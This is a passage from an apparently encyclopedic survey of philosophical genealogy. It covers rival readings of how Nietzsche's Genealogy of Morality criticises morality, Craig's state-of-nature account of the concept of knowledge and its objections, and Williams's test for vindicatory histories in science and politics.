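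The division is less clear in practice because moralities contain factual beliefs. The lambs' morality, for example, includes the belief that birds of prey are free to be gentle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* divides Nietzsche's criticism of morality into an attack on its false claims about human agency and an attack on the harm its values do to the highest kinds of people. These criticisms need different support, since someone might be persuaded that nobody has free will and stop blaming people, but still think compassion is good.

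### Punishment and its changing purposes

In section 12 of the second essay, Nietzsche warns historians against inferring why something arose from what it does now. People suppose that the eye was made to see and the hand to grasp, and that punishment was invented to punish. He replies that the cause of a thing's origin and its eventual usefulness are entirely separate. Once a practice exists, people with enough power take it over and give it new purposes, and may hide or destroy its old purpose.

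Nietzsche divides punishment into a fairly stable part, the procedure, and a changeable part, its meaning. He thinks the procedures are older than their use as punishment. He lists eleven purposes people have found for them, including preventing further harm, compensating the victim, frightening others, celebrating the defeat of an enemy and protecting the wrongdoer from worse revenge. By now these purposes have merged, and Nietzsche says nobody can state exactly why people punish. He concludes that "only something which has no history can be defined".

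Prescott-Couch mentions a simpler example from a logic textbook, in which a friend tells you not to wear a wedding ring because such rings originally symbolised the chains that kept wives from running away. Even if they did, a couple can exchange rings today without meaning that.

Nietzsche attributes these changes to the will to power, a drive to dominate that he finds in all living things. His historical point doesn't depend on this theory, since people can also put an old practice to a new use by agreement or by accident.

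The principle limits what Nietzsche can conclude from his first essay. Even if resentful priests invented the morality of compassion, kind people today may not feel resentful, and kindness may not now serve as revenge. He would need evidence that the old motive has lasted. The principle applies equally to favourable histories, as Queloz's critics later pointed out. Hume's account of property avoids the problem because it appeals to a need that his readers still had.

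### What the history contributes to revaluation

Nietzsche complains in the preface that nobody had seriously doubted the worth of moral values. It is hard to doubt a standard when no other seems possible, and his account of the nobles describes people who ranked human beings by a different standard. The account makes it easier to question the worth of moral values, though it gives no reason to think the nobles ranked people correctly.

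The history can also help a critic decide what to look for. In the preface Nietzsche says that morality may be a symptom or a mask, and that it may act on people as a remedy, a stimulant or a poison. In his story about the priest, people who learn to blame themselves for their suffering get some relief but end up worse off. A psychologist could test this claim on living people. Nietzsche asks physiologists and doctors to help assess moral values in a note at the end of the first essay.

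A historian can also show that the parts of a morality have different origins, just as punishment has several purposes. A critic might then keep some parts and reject others. Prescott-Couch traces this approach to Nietzsche's training in philology, the critical study of old texts. As a schoolboy, Nietzsche studied a poem that portrays the Gothic king Ermanarich as both a hero and a coward, and argued that the poem was inconsistent because it had many sources.

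Finally, the history changes how people feel. In the 1885 entry that distinguishes inquiry into origins from criticism, Nietzsche adds that learning of a thing's shameful origin makes people feel less regard for it and prepares them to be critical of it. He plainly uses this effect in the *Genealogy*, where he calls the makers of Christian ideals "cellar rats". By his own account, though, the disgust this produces is not evidence about what the ideals are worth.

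None of this supplies a standard for judging values. In the note at the end of the first essay, Nietzsche says that the critic must always ask "value for what?" A morality that helps a people survive as long as possible may do nothing to produce a stronger type of human being, and what is good for the majority may be bad for the few. Nietzsche cares most about the few, but a reader who cares more about the majority could accept his whole history and be glad that the slaves' revolt succeeded. He includes such a reader in the first essay, a democratic "free-thinker" who interrupts to say that the common people have won and to praise the Jews if they brought this about. Nietzsche does not argue with him, and says only that at this point he has much to keep silent about.

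## How Nietzsche's history is supposed to criticise morality

Nietzsche says that a morality's origin does not settle its worth, yet his *Genealogy*, subtitled *A Polemic*, repeatedly traces moral ideas to unflattering origins. Scholars disagree about how he meant this history to count against morality, and some doubt that he meant it to do so directly.

### Low birth

Paul Loeb gives the most direct answer in *Is There a Genetic Fallacy in Nietzsche's Genealogy of Morals?* (1995). As Queloz and Cueni describe it, he thinks Nietzsche condemns morality for its base origins, judging it by aristocratic standards. The nobles of the first essay use "good" to mean well-born, so they might well judge a morality, like a man, by its ancestors. An argument on these lines would go:

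1. Whatever comes from base people or base motives is itself base.
2. Christian morality came from the resentment of people too weak to fight.
3. Therefore Christian morality is base.

A critic who calls this a genetic fallacy assumes that ancestry is irrelevant, which a noble would deny. The reading also explains how Nietzsche could trace reason back to cruelty without thinking less of reason, since his nobles despise weakness but are not ashamed of cruelty.

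The book's title seems to favour Loeb, since a genealogy ordinarily records someone's ancestry. But Stevens, in *On the Morals of Genealogy*, points out that Nietzsche derides Rée as a genealogist and does not recommend genealogy as an improvement on history. The comparison with a regime in the 1884 notebook entry is a bigger problem for Loeb. Nietzsche's nobles pride themselves on being truthful, so the regime's origin in deceit is base by their standards too, yet Nietzsche doesn't count it against the regime. Even if Loeb is right about Nietzsche, the argument gives anyone who doubts that baseness is inherited no reason to think less of morality.

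### Mistaken beliefs

On the reading in Raymond Geuss's *Nietzsche and Genealogy* (1994), Nietzsche's criticism relies on the Christian's own standards. According to Srinivasan, Geuss thinks Nietzsche wants to show that common beliefs about the origin of Christian values are false. If a Christian who believes that his values came from God learns that they came from hatred, Geuss expects him to lose confidence in them, which would destabilise the Christian way of life.

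This fits both the exception Nietzsche allows in 1884, for values whose force depends on a belief about their origin, and his claim in *Twilight of the Idols* that Christian morality stands or falls with belief in God. But the book's history would then challenge only believers, and not George Eliot, who had already stopped believing that God commanded her morality. Aaron Ridley, whom Queloz and Cueni mention as taking a similar line, thinks Nietzsche was not addressing only Christians, so his reading needs some belief about the origin of values that atheists share.

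Peter Kail (2011) is concerned with moral beliefs themselves, not with what people believe about their history. In Srinivasan's summary, Kail thinks Nietzsche uses the causes of moral beliefs and concepts to cast doubt on whether they fit moral reality. For example, if weak people call humility good because it consoles them, they would call it good whether or not it was. This would undercut their belief, as Hume's story undercuts popular religion.

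Srinivasan doubts that arguments of this kind succeed. If this one did, it would remove the support for noble morality as well as slave morality. Nietzsche's nobles called strength good because they were strong, which is no better evidence for their values. The argument also would not help a reader decide which morality has done more for human beings, which is the question Nietzsche says he is asking.

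### Effects and feelings

In *Nietzsche on Morality*, Leiter (2015) treats the *Genealogy* as part of a larger attempt to revalue all values. On his account, Nietzsche objects to morality mainly because of what it does to "higher men", the people capable of the greatest achievements. Queloz and Cueni describe this reading as a kind of ideology critique, meant to free such people from a morality that stifles them. The argument depends on the claims that a morality is objectionable if it prevents higher men from flourishing, and that the morality of compassion and equality does prevent them. Neither claim is about the past, so the reading fits Nietzsche's denial in *The Gay Science* that a morality's origin settles its value.

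It is hard to say in what sense the morality Nietzsche attacks is bad. In the first edition of his book, Leiter held that Nietzsche believes in objective, non-moral facts about what is good for a person, but he withdrew this in the second. If there are no such facts, even the claim that morality harms Goethe or Napoleon depends on somebody's view of what a good life for them would be. Nietzsche can try to win readers over to his view, but he cannot accuse those who reject it of getting a fact wrong.

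Christopher Janaway, in *Beyond Selflessness* (2007), emphasises how Nietzsche wins his readers over. Queloz and Cueni take him to mean that Nietzsche uses powerful rhetoric to change how his readers feel, and they object that Nietzsche also offers a reasoned critique. Nietzsche can do both, since a reader who has always felt that compassion is beyond criticism may need to feel some distaste for it before he will listen to an argument. But a skilful writer could produce the same distaste for courage, so the distaste alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with compassion.

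Janaway's reading does have an advantage if the history is unreliable. He needs the history only to move people, whereas Geuss and Kail need it to be roughly true, because a false account of where values came from would not correct anyone's beliefs about them. Millgram points out that Nietzsche promises in the preface to rely on what scholars can document, and then sets much of his story among prehistoric "half-animals" who left no documents. Millgram thinks Nietzsche did this on purpose. The book's first sentence says that "we men of knowledge" are unknown to ourselves, and Millgram takes the narrator to be one of them, a scholar who keeps forgetting what he has just said. Carelessness would explain many of the same lapses.

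### How an attack on some values spreads to all of them

Queloz and Cueni argue that many interpreters, in trying to get criticism out of the history, give Nietzsche an argument of the same form. They call it local genealogical debunking, because its target is only some values. With V for those values and O for their origin, it comes to this:

1. A genealogy shows that values V have origin O.
2. People regard V as authoritative on grounds that are incompatible with V's having origin O.
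3. If people regard V as authoritative on such grounds, and V does have origin O, they should call V into question.
4. Therefore they should call V into question.

Interpreters have filled in O in four ways. The values may have come from shameful motives in the past, such as hatred and cruelty, or may express shameful motives now. They may have begun as tools for meeting needs, although people think of them as more than tools. Or they may be the product of accidents that give no reason to prefer these values to their rivals.

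Queloz and Cueni deny that the argument threatens only Christian values, though it appears to. They think hatred is an embarrassing origin because of an assumption about what all genuine values are like, not because of humility, chastity or any other particular Christian value. They call this assumption the *ascetic conception of values*. On this conception, whatever is highly valuable must have a high origin, with no connection to chance, animal urges, human needs, self-interest or struggles for power. Nietzsche attributes the assumption to metaphysicians in section 2 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), the companion to the *Genealogy*. He thinks it led philosophers to place the highest things in the mind of God or in Plato's realm of forms.

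Nietzsche also thinks that all the things people now call good came from things they now call bad. Put together with the ascetic conception, this gives what Queloz and Cueni call global genealogical debunking:

1. Genealogy is bound to show that all our values have origins of kind O.
2. We regard all our values as authoritative on grounds that are incompatible with such origins.
3. If so, we should call all our values into question.
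4. Therefore genealogy is bound to show that we should call all our values into question.

We would have to give up humility, but also honesty, courage and anything Nietzsche might want to put in their place. The result is nihilism, and Nietzsche is not a nihilist in this sense, since he ranks some values above others. Queloz and Cueni conclude that the local argument cannot be his own.

This conclusion seems right for shameful motives and accidents, which Nietzsche expects to find everywhere, but it is less convincing for Geuss's version. Somebody who obeys a rule only because he thinks God commanded it has a reason to reconsider when he learns that God did not. He need not assume that all values require a high origin, any more than a citizen who rejects a rigged referendum must assume that every good policy comes from a vote. So an argument from one false belief about one origin need not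 extend to all values. Nietzsche's remarks about Eliot can be read as an argument about a morality of commands or as a warning about atheists who have not noticed how much else depended on God.

### Nietzsche against debunking

Queloz and Cueni prefer the second way, and describe three stages of atheism. An atheist at the first stage gives up God but keeps Christian morality, as Eliot did. At the second stage, he realises that no value has the kind of origin he thought values needed, and concludes that nothing has value. At the third, he gives up the demand for a pure origin and can again regard some things as valuable. They compare the nihilist at the second stage to someone who stops believing in God and infers that everything is permitted, because he still thinks that only a God could forbid anything.

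On their reading Nietzsche wants to move people to the third stage, and his argument runs:

1. People's understanding of why their values have authority includes the assumption that genuine values cannot have low or shameful origins.
2. All values have origins that people will regard as low or shameful, so this assumption allows genealogy to debunk all of them.
3. People must therefore call all their values into question, which leads to nihilism, or else give up the assumption.
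4. They should avoid nihilism at all costs.
5. Therefore they should give up the assumption.

This would explain why Nietzsche tells ugly stories that, by his own account, prove nothing about worth. The stories move complacent atheists from the first stage to the second, and the attack on asceticism then helps them leave it. It also matters less whether the stories are true, because a reader can find out whether he holds the ascetic conception by asking whether he would feel threatened if they were. Lemos, in *Nietzsche, a genealogia e a falácia genética*, likewise sees Nietzsche as a critic of people who commit the genetic fallacy, but argues from Nietzsche's view that values are expressions of the will to power.

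The premise about avoiding nihilism is the hardest to accept. On this premise, people should drop an assumption because of what will happen to them if they keep it, and a convinced nihilist will call that wishful thinking. Nietzsche cannot easily object, since he praises scholars for preferring an ugly truth to a pleasant falsehood. Queloz and Cueni could reply with a point they stress, that for Nietzsche the ascetic conception is itself a moral judgement, an interpretation that people bring to the facts. If so, it is reasonable to ask whether it helps people to live, as Nietzsche asks of other values. But this reply will satisfy only a reader who already agrees that the conception is not simply true.

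Giving up the ascetic conception allows a history to count for or against a value in a different way, for example by showing that the value damages people's health or fails to suit different types of people. It does not make anyone's values good. Queloz and Cueni therefore present their reading as complementing readings like Leiter's. Their reading preserves Nietzsche's criticism of Christian values, so long as that criticism concerns the effects of those values.

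### What a morality does

Srinivasan also thinks Nietzsche cares about what moral ideas do, but she gives the history a larger role. She uses "representations" for the beliefs, concepts and values through which people understand the world. On her reading, Nietzsche is largely indifferent to whether moral representations are accurate. He asks, as Michel Foucault later would, which practices they sustain and whose power they protect. On this view, modern morality holds back the strongest people, and this effect helps explain why it arose and why it lasts. Its function is therefore to oppress them. Someone studying only the present could discover the effect, but would need a history to learn that the morality persists because of it.

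Srinivasan's clearest example is a dispute about human rights. The historian Samuel Moyn dates the rise of human rights talk to the 1970s. He suggests that it has legitimated Western intervention in poorer countries, and that its concern with giving everyone enough has allowed inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that one might as well blame justice or mercy for failing to transform the world. He says human rights are moral demands, distinct from people's fallible attempts to meet them. Srinivasan answers that Moyn is explaining why human rights talk became so successful, and that it did so partly because powerful people could use it to defend the status quo. Her answer depends on how good that explanation is. If human rights talk spread because it helped prisoners, its usefulness to governments would be a side effect.

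Srinivasan acknowledges that functional explanations also face a general puzzle, because an effect comes too late to cause the thing that produces it. She suggests that people may have introduced a representation because they foresaw its effects, or that some process like natural selection may have preserved it because of them. She leaves open how such selection works in a society. She also considers Nietzsche's warning, in his discussion of punishment, against confusing what a practice did with what it does now. She replies that a genealogy traces a practice down to the present, including why it survived. Nietzsche's genealogy does this very thinly, and its first essay gets from the Renaissance to Napoleon in one section.

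Srinivasan adds that a history can show people how to change their representations. In section 14 of the first essay, Nietzsche sends an imaginary visitor into a workshop where people manufacture ideals and call cowardice "patience". Srinivasan, following the historian Quentin Skinner, identifies this as *paradiastole*, a technique from ancient rhetoric in which a speaker redescribes an action to make it look better or worse. Nietzsche is impressed by the skill of the slaves' revolt even as he calls it a lie. If people made the present morality by redescribing things, other people might unmake it in the same way. Srinivasan calls this *worldmaking*. In the second essay, Nietzsche looks forward to a "reverse experiment" by someone strong enough to attempt it.

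Srinivasan thinks new descriptions can change the world in two ways. First, they can change how people treat what is already there. Someone who says "sex worker" instead of "prostitute" is more likely to ask whether the woman has labour rights than whether she would do this unpaid. Second, and more controversially, descriptions can create what they describe, as when men's expectation that women are submissive makes women submissive. But one person's new description does nothing unless others adopt it, including people who stand to lose by it. In Nietzsche's history, the slaves had to believe that they were good, and the masters had to believe that they themselves were evil. Srinivasan thinks Nietzsche relied too much on the lone creative spirit. She prefers the example of the feminist legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, who argued that the law defined rape from men's point of view and looked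 for a different description in women's conversations with each other about their experience.

Parts of the *Genealogy* do not fit this reading. Srinivasan says the slaves' revolt involved a conscious attempt to change how people represented things, but Nietzsche's story seems to work only if the weak did not know they had invented hell. Nietzsche also argues that the lambs' belief in free will is false, and this argument would matter much less if he cared only about the belief's effects.

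### Evidence for and against the readings

If Loeb is right, the book is subversive in the strongest sense, since the history by itself shows that the morality is base. Geuss and Kail think it subverts people's beliefs about the source of their values or about right and wrong. For Leiter and Srinivasan, it is subversive because it shows, or helps to show, that a morality harms certain people. On Janaway's reading, Nietzsche weakens readers' attachment to morality. Queloz and Cueni think the history subverts all values for readers who hold the ascetic conception, and that Nietzsche wants them to abandon it.

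A passage in which Nietzsche called a value worthless simply because of who invented it would support Loeb. Where Nietzsche addresses the question directly, he says the opposite, but those passages are in *The Gay Science* and the notebooks, so how much they count depends on whether readers may use other works to interpret the *Genealogy*. Leiter says that nobody can read the *Genealogy* in isolation from Nietzsche's other works, while Millgram deliberately quotes only the *Genealogy*. The same choice affects Queloz and Cueni, whose clearest evidence that Nietzsche rejects the ascetic conception of values is in *Beyond Good and Evil* and other books. Within the *Genealogy* they rely mostly on the third essay, which does help them against Geuss. Nietzsche argues there that atheist scholars are still under the influence of the ascetic ideal, so he cannot be writing only for people who think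 their values come from God.

The choice between Leiter and Srinivasan depends on whether Nietzsche needed a history. In the preface he treats it as one means among many. This fits Leiter's view that the harm could be established in other ways. If Nietzsche had thought that the harm was morality's function, and that only its history could reveal this, he would have had reason to give that history a larger role.

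## Craig's genealogy of the concept of knowledge, 1990

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Craig (1990) tries to explain why people have a concept of knowledge. Unlike Nietzsche's *Genealogy*, his account contains almost no history. He imagines a community whose members need information from one another, and asks what concept they would develop to help them get it. This method resembles the one Hobbes uses to explain the state. Craig began to call it genealogy only in 2007.

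### From definition to purpose

Philosophers since Plato have tried to define knowledge by finding conditions that every case of knowledge meets and nothing else does. On the usual definition, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reasons for believing it. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this definition. In a well-known case of the same type, a woman reads three o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people would say that she doesn't know the time. Philosophers added conditions to exclude such cases, and others found counterexamples to the new definitions.

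Craig thought the project itself was partly to blame. In a 1987 paper, quoted in *Craig and the purpose of knowledge*, he points out that people have intuitions both about which cases count as knowledge and about what makes a case count, and that the two may conflict. For example, a sceptic may persuade someone that knowledge requires certainty, and then show her that she is certain of almost nothing she says she knows. She then has to give up one of these intuitions, but she can't use her intuitions to decide which.

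Craig proposes starting with a hypothesis about what the concept of knowledge does for people and working out what a concept with that role would be like. He then compares the result with the concept people have. If the two differ greatly, he says, the hypothesis is the first thing to give up.

Craig bases his hypothesis on who uses the concept and when. He took from Williams the point that philosophers tend to think about knowledge like examiners, who already have the answer and ask whether a candidate knows it. People more often need the concept when they are inquirers, who lack the answer and want to find somebody who has it. In *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Queloz (2021) stresses that Craig is asking about the concept of knowledge, not knowledge itself. An antelope needs to know where the water is, but it may not need to think of other antelopes as knowing or not knowing.

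### The good informant

Craig starts by assuming that human beings need true beliefs about their surroundings. They can get some by looking, remembering and reasoning, but nobody can be everywhere at once. For example, Fred, who is up a tree, can see a tiger approaching the village, while his neighbours on the ground can't. They need a way to identify him as the person to ask.

Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, describe the imaginary community as small and cooperative, with members who talk face to face and have unequal skills. An inquirer there wants an informant who is:

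1. as likely to be right as her present purposes require;
2. honest;
3. able to convince her;
4. accessible to her here and now;
5. intelligible to her;
6. recognisable to her as a good informant on the question.

The last condition matters because she cannot check the answer herself, or she would not need to ask. She has to rely on some other sign that she can detect and that usually goes with being right. If she is asking about tigers, being up a tree is a good sign. Craig suggests that if she is looking for an address in a modern city, being a taxi driver is a good sign.

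Craig offers the list as a description of the typical case, not a definition, and people may go on using the concept when some of the conditions are missing. He also distinguishes informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information. A man who comes indoors soaking wet, for example, is evidence that it is raining whether or not he says anything. The philosopher Miranda Fricker attaches great importance to this distinction in *Group Testimony?*.

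Martin Kusch calls someone who fits the description a "protoknower", because the villagers' concept is not yet the concept of knowledge. Whether Fred is a protoknower depends on who is asking and what she needs. A villager applies the concept only to other people, since she has no reason to look for an informant when she already has the answer. The villagers also have no concept that would let them object if Fred is right by luck.

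### Objectivisation

Craig thinks that people would soon have reason to make the concept less dependent on their own situation, a process he calls objectivisation. The same thing happens to many other concepts. Someone who could think of things only as useful to her here and now would overlook a stream that she will need when she is thirsty, and fruit that her taller brother can reach but she cannot. To exchange advice, the two of them need ways of describing the fruit that do not depend on who is hungry.

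For informants, Craig describes four changes. People start asking whether they themselves would be good informants, because somebody else wants to know who can help. They also recommend informants to others, whose purposes may be more demanding than their own. They come to rely on such recommendations, so they can count someone as a good informant without detecting any sign of it themselves. Finally, a group hunting together may care only that one member knows where the herd is, not whether each of them can get the information from him.

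As people recommend an informant to more inquirers, he has to meet higher standards. The limit is someone reliable enough for any inquirer, whatever is at stake. The concept of a good informant also becomes less closely tied to actually informing people. In an example from Queloz's *Genealogy and Knowledge-First Epistemology* (2018), Luigi knows where he buried Mario's body but won't tell anyone. He is useless as an informant, although he is as likely to be right as any inquirer could want. Craig argues that this process ends in the concept of knowledge.

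### What the model explains

The model accounts for the stopped clock case. The woman who reads the clock would give the right answer if asked at three o'clock but a wrong one if asked ten minutes later. People who choose informants in advance, or recommend them to others, cannot rely on luck, so they have reason to want a concept that excludes it.

Craig's genealogy also suggests why so many definitions of knowledge have seemed nearly right. Some philosophers say that the fact must cause the belief, and others that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Others require a reliable method or good reasons. Fred meets all these conditions. The tiger's presence causes him to believe it is there, he would not have believed it otherwise, his eyesight is reliable, and he can say what he saw. Each condition usually marks a good informant, and on Craig's view the theories conflict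 only when their supporters insist that one condition must be met in every case.

Craig also uses objectivisation to explain scepticism. The more purposes an informant has to serve, the fewer people qualify, and hardly anyone is reliable enough for every possible purpose. Kusch and McKenna report the objection that this is a central tension in Craig's account, since a standard nobody meets would not help anyone choose an informant. Craig replies that the tension is real and that it explains why scepticism arises and is so hard to answer. People have good practical reasons both to raise the standard and to keep it low enough to meet.

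Craig's model explains an impressive range of features from a simple starting point, but he knew what he had to explain before he built it. Kusch and McKenna themselves say that it "retrodicts" these features rather than predicting them. The fit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, and someone who started from another function might be able to explain the same features.

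### What the account vindicates

In 2007 Craig distinguished subversive genealogies from vindicatory ones. His own genealogy supports the concept of knowledge as Hume's account supports property. People need to find good informants, the concept helps them do so, and, as Craig points out, the circumstances that would lead people to form it still exist. Nietzsche's warning against confusing a practice's original purpose with its present one hardly applies here, because Craig claims people still have this need.

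Craig's account shows that people have reason to keep the concept of knowledge, but it does not support any particular claim to know something. Villagers who consult an astrologer about the harvest have reason to want the concept because they need a good informant, but they misapply it if they say that he knows when the rain will come. The account also does not refute the sceptic, who could agree that it is useful to tell better informants from worse ones and still deny that even the best of them knows anything.

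The concept may also serve some people better than others. Fricker objects that Craig's village has no politics, and Kusch and McKenna agree. If the villagers distrust women, they will not recognise a woman who climbs the tree as someone to ask, even though she sees the tiger as clearly as Fred does. She is denied credit she deserves, and the villagers may die because they did not ask her. Fricker treats this as a reason to add to Craig's model rather than abandon it, and she builds on it in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007).

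Kusch and McKenna suggest that Craig's account may undermine the philosophical belief that there is a single correct set of standards for knowledge, independent of any culture. On Craig's account, the concept of knowledge depends on facts about human beings, and omniscient creatures would have no use for it. Hume's account of justice likewise supported a practice while undermining a belief about it. But a defender of absolute standards can reply that people who need reliable informants have a reason to adopt standards that pick out those who really are reliable, so the concept's practical origin does not show that its standards are merely local.

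### Objections to the model

People say that somebody knows something for many reasons, such as to signal that a question is closed, reassure a listener, honour an expert or decide whom to blame. Several philosophers think that one of these purposes, rather than identifying informants, is the concept's main function. Kusch and McKenna reply that a concept can have more than one proper function, as a Swiss Army knife is both a knife and a saw. They add that nobody has worked out the rival proposals as fully as Craig worked out his. This greater detail is a reason to take Craig's proposal seriously, but it doesn't show that the proposal is true.

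Their first reply conflicts with Craig's claim to have found the core of the concept. Kusch had already argued, in *Knowledge and Certainties in the Epistemic State of Nature* (2011), that Craig should give up the core and treat knowledge as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family-resemblance concept, whose instances overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. This revision does little to weaken the vindication, since having several uses doesn't make a concept less worth having.

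Mikkel Gerken offers counterexamples to the idea that we say people know things in order to recommend them as informants. In one, someone interested in the history of science remarks that in 1616 Galileo knew that the Earth orbits the sun. The speaker is not recommending Galileo to anyone, and the listener already knows that the Earth orbits the sun. Kusch and McKenna answer that the remark says Galileo *was* a good informant on the question. In another case, Samson tells his wife Sally that there is coffee in the pot. Sally, who has often told him that she hates coffee, answers that she knows there is. Kusch and McKenna take her to mean that she needs no informant, and on their reading Samson has to work out why.

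The second answer seems strained, and Craig has a simpler one. He considered the objection that someone can be a knower without being a good informant, or vice versa, and replied that people may introduce a concept to meet one need and then use it for other things too. For example, people who developed the concept of distance to plan journeys could still apply it to the stars.

Contextualists and relativists both appeal to Craig's model, but they disagree about what it implies for the word "know". Over lunch, someone with good but inconclusive evidence may say that she knows Isla was at a party, though she would not say so to the police. Contextualists conclude that the word expresses different standards in different settings. John MacFarlane, a relativist, thinks that people judge every claim to know by the standards of whoever is now assessing it, so they don't have to remember the standard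 behind each claim. Kusch and McKenna think that Craig's model can explain why each view is attractive. This suggests that knowing what the concept is for does not settle exactly what the word means.

Fricker has raised the more general worry that a state of nature leaves a philosopher free to build in his own preferences. Kusch and McKenna reply that Craig is building a model, as scientists do when they leave out or distort some features of what they study. Critics can ask whether each step in the model is plausible and whether the resulting concept resembles ours. Williams, for example, objected that Craig takes the villagers' willingness to share information for granted, and he tried to explain that willingness in his own genealogy of truthfulness.

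Craig says that the state of nature is a situation that recurs in every society, such as when a stranger in town has to decide whom to ask for directions, rather than a period like the Pleistocene. Queloz goes further and doubts that any community ever had only the simple concept in Craig's state of nature, because people who cooperate would have needed a more objective one from the start. On his reading, the later stages of Craig's story are less simplified versions of a model, not later periods in history. Craig considers the needs one at a time to show what each contributes, though in real life they operate together.

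This reading protects Craig from historical objections. It also means that his case for the concept would still hold if he dropped the story and described only the needs, which may be why some philosophers call the approach "function-first epistemology".

### Views that take knowledge as basic

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), agrees with Craig that the search for a definition of knowledge has failed, but argues that the concept has no simpler parts and that philosophers should use it to explain other things. He treats seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained as ways of knowing, and mere belief as something like botched knowledge. He also asks why Craig should start from a need for true beliefs rather than a need for knowledge.

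Queloz answers that Craig can start from something neutral. Inquirers need to find out the truth, and the model works whether this means having true beliefs or having knowledge. In his book, Queloz adds an argument from Williams that favours Williamson. Without magic, people cannot get true beliefs just by wanting them. They need methods that generally produce true beliefs, and they cannot make it their policy to be right by accident. Williams concludes that, in practice, anyone who seeks the truth is seeking knowledge.

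A related complaint is that Craig defines a good informant as someone with a true belief, which would make belief part of the concept of knowledge after all. Queloz replies that an inquirer cares whether the informant is likely to tell her the truth. Informants usually believe what they say, but Craig allows that any other condition that reliably accompanies telling the truth could replace belief.

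Elizabeth Fricker objects that the villagers already need the concept Craig is trying to explain. If people should tell others only what they know, and if seeing a tiger involves knowing that it is there, villagers who tell each other what they have seen seem to have the concept of knowledge from the start. Steven Reynolds suggests giving them substitute concepts that let them report how things look without implying that anyone knows anything. Queloz thinks it is enough that Craig *could* do this. A model can separate things that always occur together, as long as it still shows which needs the concept meets. This seems right if the model is about what the concept does, but the circularity would be much more serious if Craig were describing how people first acquired it.

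The remaining conflict is over whether a basic concept can have a genealogy. Queloz points out that a concept may have no simpler parts and yet have developed from an earlier one. He then argues from Craig's model that if people who need informants are bound to need an objective concept, only the concept of knowledge will do, and any human society would find it hard to manage without it. He calls the concept "practically basic" and says that this supports the claim that it is basic in Williamson's sense.

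Craig's account gives only slight support to Williamson's view that knowledge is primitive, because a concept can be indispensable and still be definable. Every society probably needs a concept of a mother, for example, but people can define a mother as a female parent. Kusch and McKenna think that Craig's account even removes one of Williamson's reasons for his view. Williamson took the failure of definitions as a sign that knowledge is primitive, but definitions would also fail if people had shaped the concept to suit many different inquirers and had never needed it to have precise boundaries.

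## Williams on histories in which one outlook replaces another

Craig's model shows why people without a concept of knowledge would want one. But people who meet a new idea usually already have an outlook, Williams's term for a connected body of beliefs, concepts and values, and the new idea has to replace parts of it. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, Williams (2000) asks when the history of how one outlook replaced another supports the later one.

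### The test

Physicists can do physics without knowing its history, because they take that history to be a series of discoveries. Williams says that a history can be one of discovery only if the later outlook makes sense of itself, of the earlier outlook and of the change between them, in terms that give people on both sides "reason to recognize the transition as an improvement". He calls an explanation that meets this condition vindicatory.

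Williams's use of "vindicatory" here is narrower than the use that includes Hume on property or Craig on knowledge. Hume and Craig compare having a practice with lacking it, and their arguments don't depend on anyone's predecessors agreeing. Williams's use here also differs from the test he applied to truthfulness in 2002, which concerns whether people can value something for its own sake.

People who held the earlier outlook need only *have* a reason to accept the change, so a history can be vindicatory even if a stubborn physicist rejects the better theory. But Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, takes Williams to mean a reason that people can find within their own outlook. Otherwise a modern democrat could say that every eighteenth-century duke had reason to welcome equality just because equality is right, and almost any change would count as vindicated so long as the winners approved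 of it.

Williams thinks that the history of modern natural science is typically vindicatory. The later theory explains the observations that supported the earlier one, and the earlier theory turns out to be a special or limited case of the later. Srinivasan illustrates this with the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's. Einstein's theory gives almost the same results as Newton's for objects moving much slower than light, which explains why Newton's predictions were so good. It also accounts for a small shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers could not fully explain with Newton's theory. Newton's followers already wanted accurate predictions, so they had reason to welcome the change.

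A later outlook can pass the test and still be false. Suppose astrologers replace their tables of the planets' positions with more accurate ones. Astrologers of the older school also wanted accurate tables, so they have reason to call this an improvement, but the horoscopes are no more reliable. Queloz (2017), in *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?*, distinguishes histories of discovery, progress and change, and the astrologers' history is at most one of progress.

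### Why liberalism did not win an argument

Williams then applies the test to ethics and politics, using the change from the ancien régime, the hierarchical order that came before modern Europe, to liberalism and its belief in equal rights. Liberals today have arguments against hierarchy, but when they ask how these arguments came to persuade people, they find that the arguments are part of what changed. To win an argument, the early liberals would have had to share with their opponents some aim that liberal ideas served better. Williams sees little reason to think they did, because people's ideas of freedom and reason were changing too. He concludes that liberalism prevailed, though not necessarily by winning an argument.

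Williams makes the same point by comparing two kinds of crisis. When a scientific theory is in crisis, its supporters and critics agree that something needs explaining, and they largely agree on what would count as an explanation. The old political order mainly suffered crises of confidence and legitimacy, and a subject who stops believing that the king has a right to command him is not looking for a better explanation of the same facts.

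Some philosophers, such as Hegel and Marx, have told histories that vindicate the change. In one version, human beings have always wanted freedom and have gradually achieved more of it. If that were true, a duke and a liberal could in principle compare how well each order provided it. Williams observes that philosophers in his own tradition don't believe such histories but don't discuss them either. He thinks they have to. Without a vindicatory history, a liberal can still say that the duke was wrong, but she means only that his outlook fails by arguments designed to make such outlooks fail. Williams doubts that so thin a claim is worth making.

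Williams called his own position a relativism of distance. As Prospect's *Bernard Williams’s reckoning with history* (2026) explains, he thought that people should refrain from judging cultures so remote that their values are no longer a real option. Nobody today can become a samurai, so there is little point in telling the samurai that they were mistaken. But when a rival outlook is still a live option, people may have to choose between it and their own. Srinivasan notes that in some such cases Williams thinks it appropriate for people to affirm their own values and reject the other side's.

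### The earlier contrast between science and ethics

Williams had already separated science from ethics in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where he asked why people come to agree. According to Srinivasan, he held that a subject is objective only if the best explanation of agreement includes the idea that the judgement represents how things are. Chemists, for example, may agree that water is H2O because it is H2O. Williams thought the best explanation of ethical agreement would come from history, psychology or anthropology. Villagers may agree that thrift is good because they all had thrifty parents, and this explanation works whether or not thrift is good.

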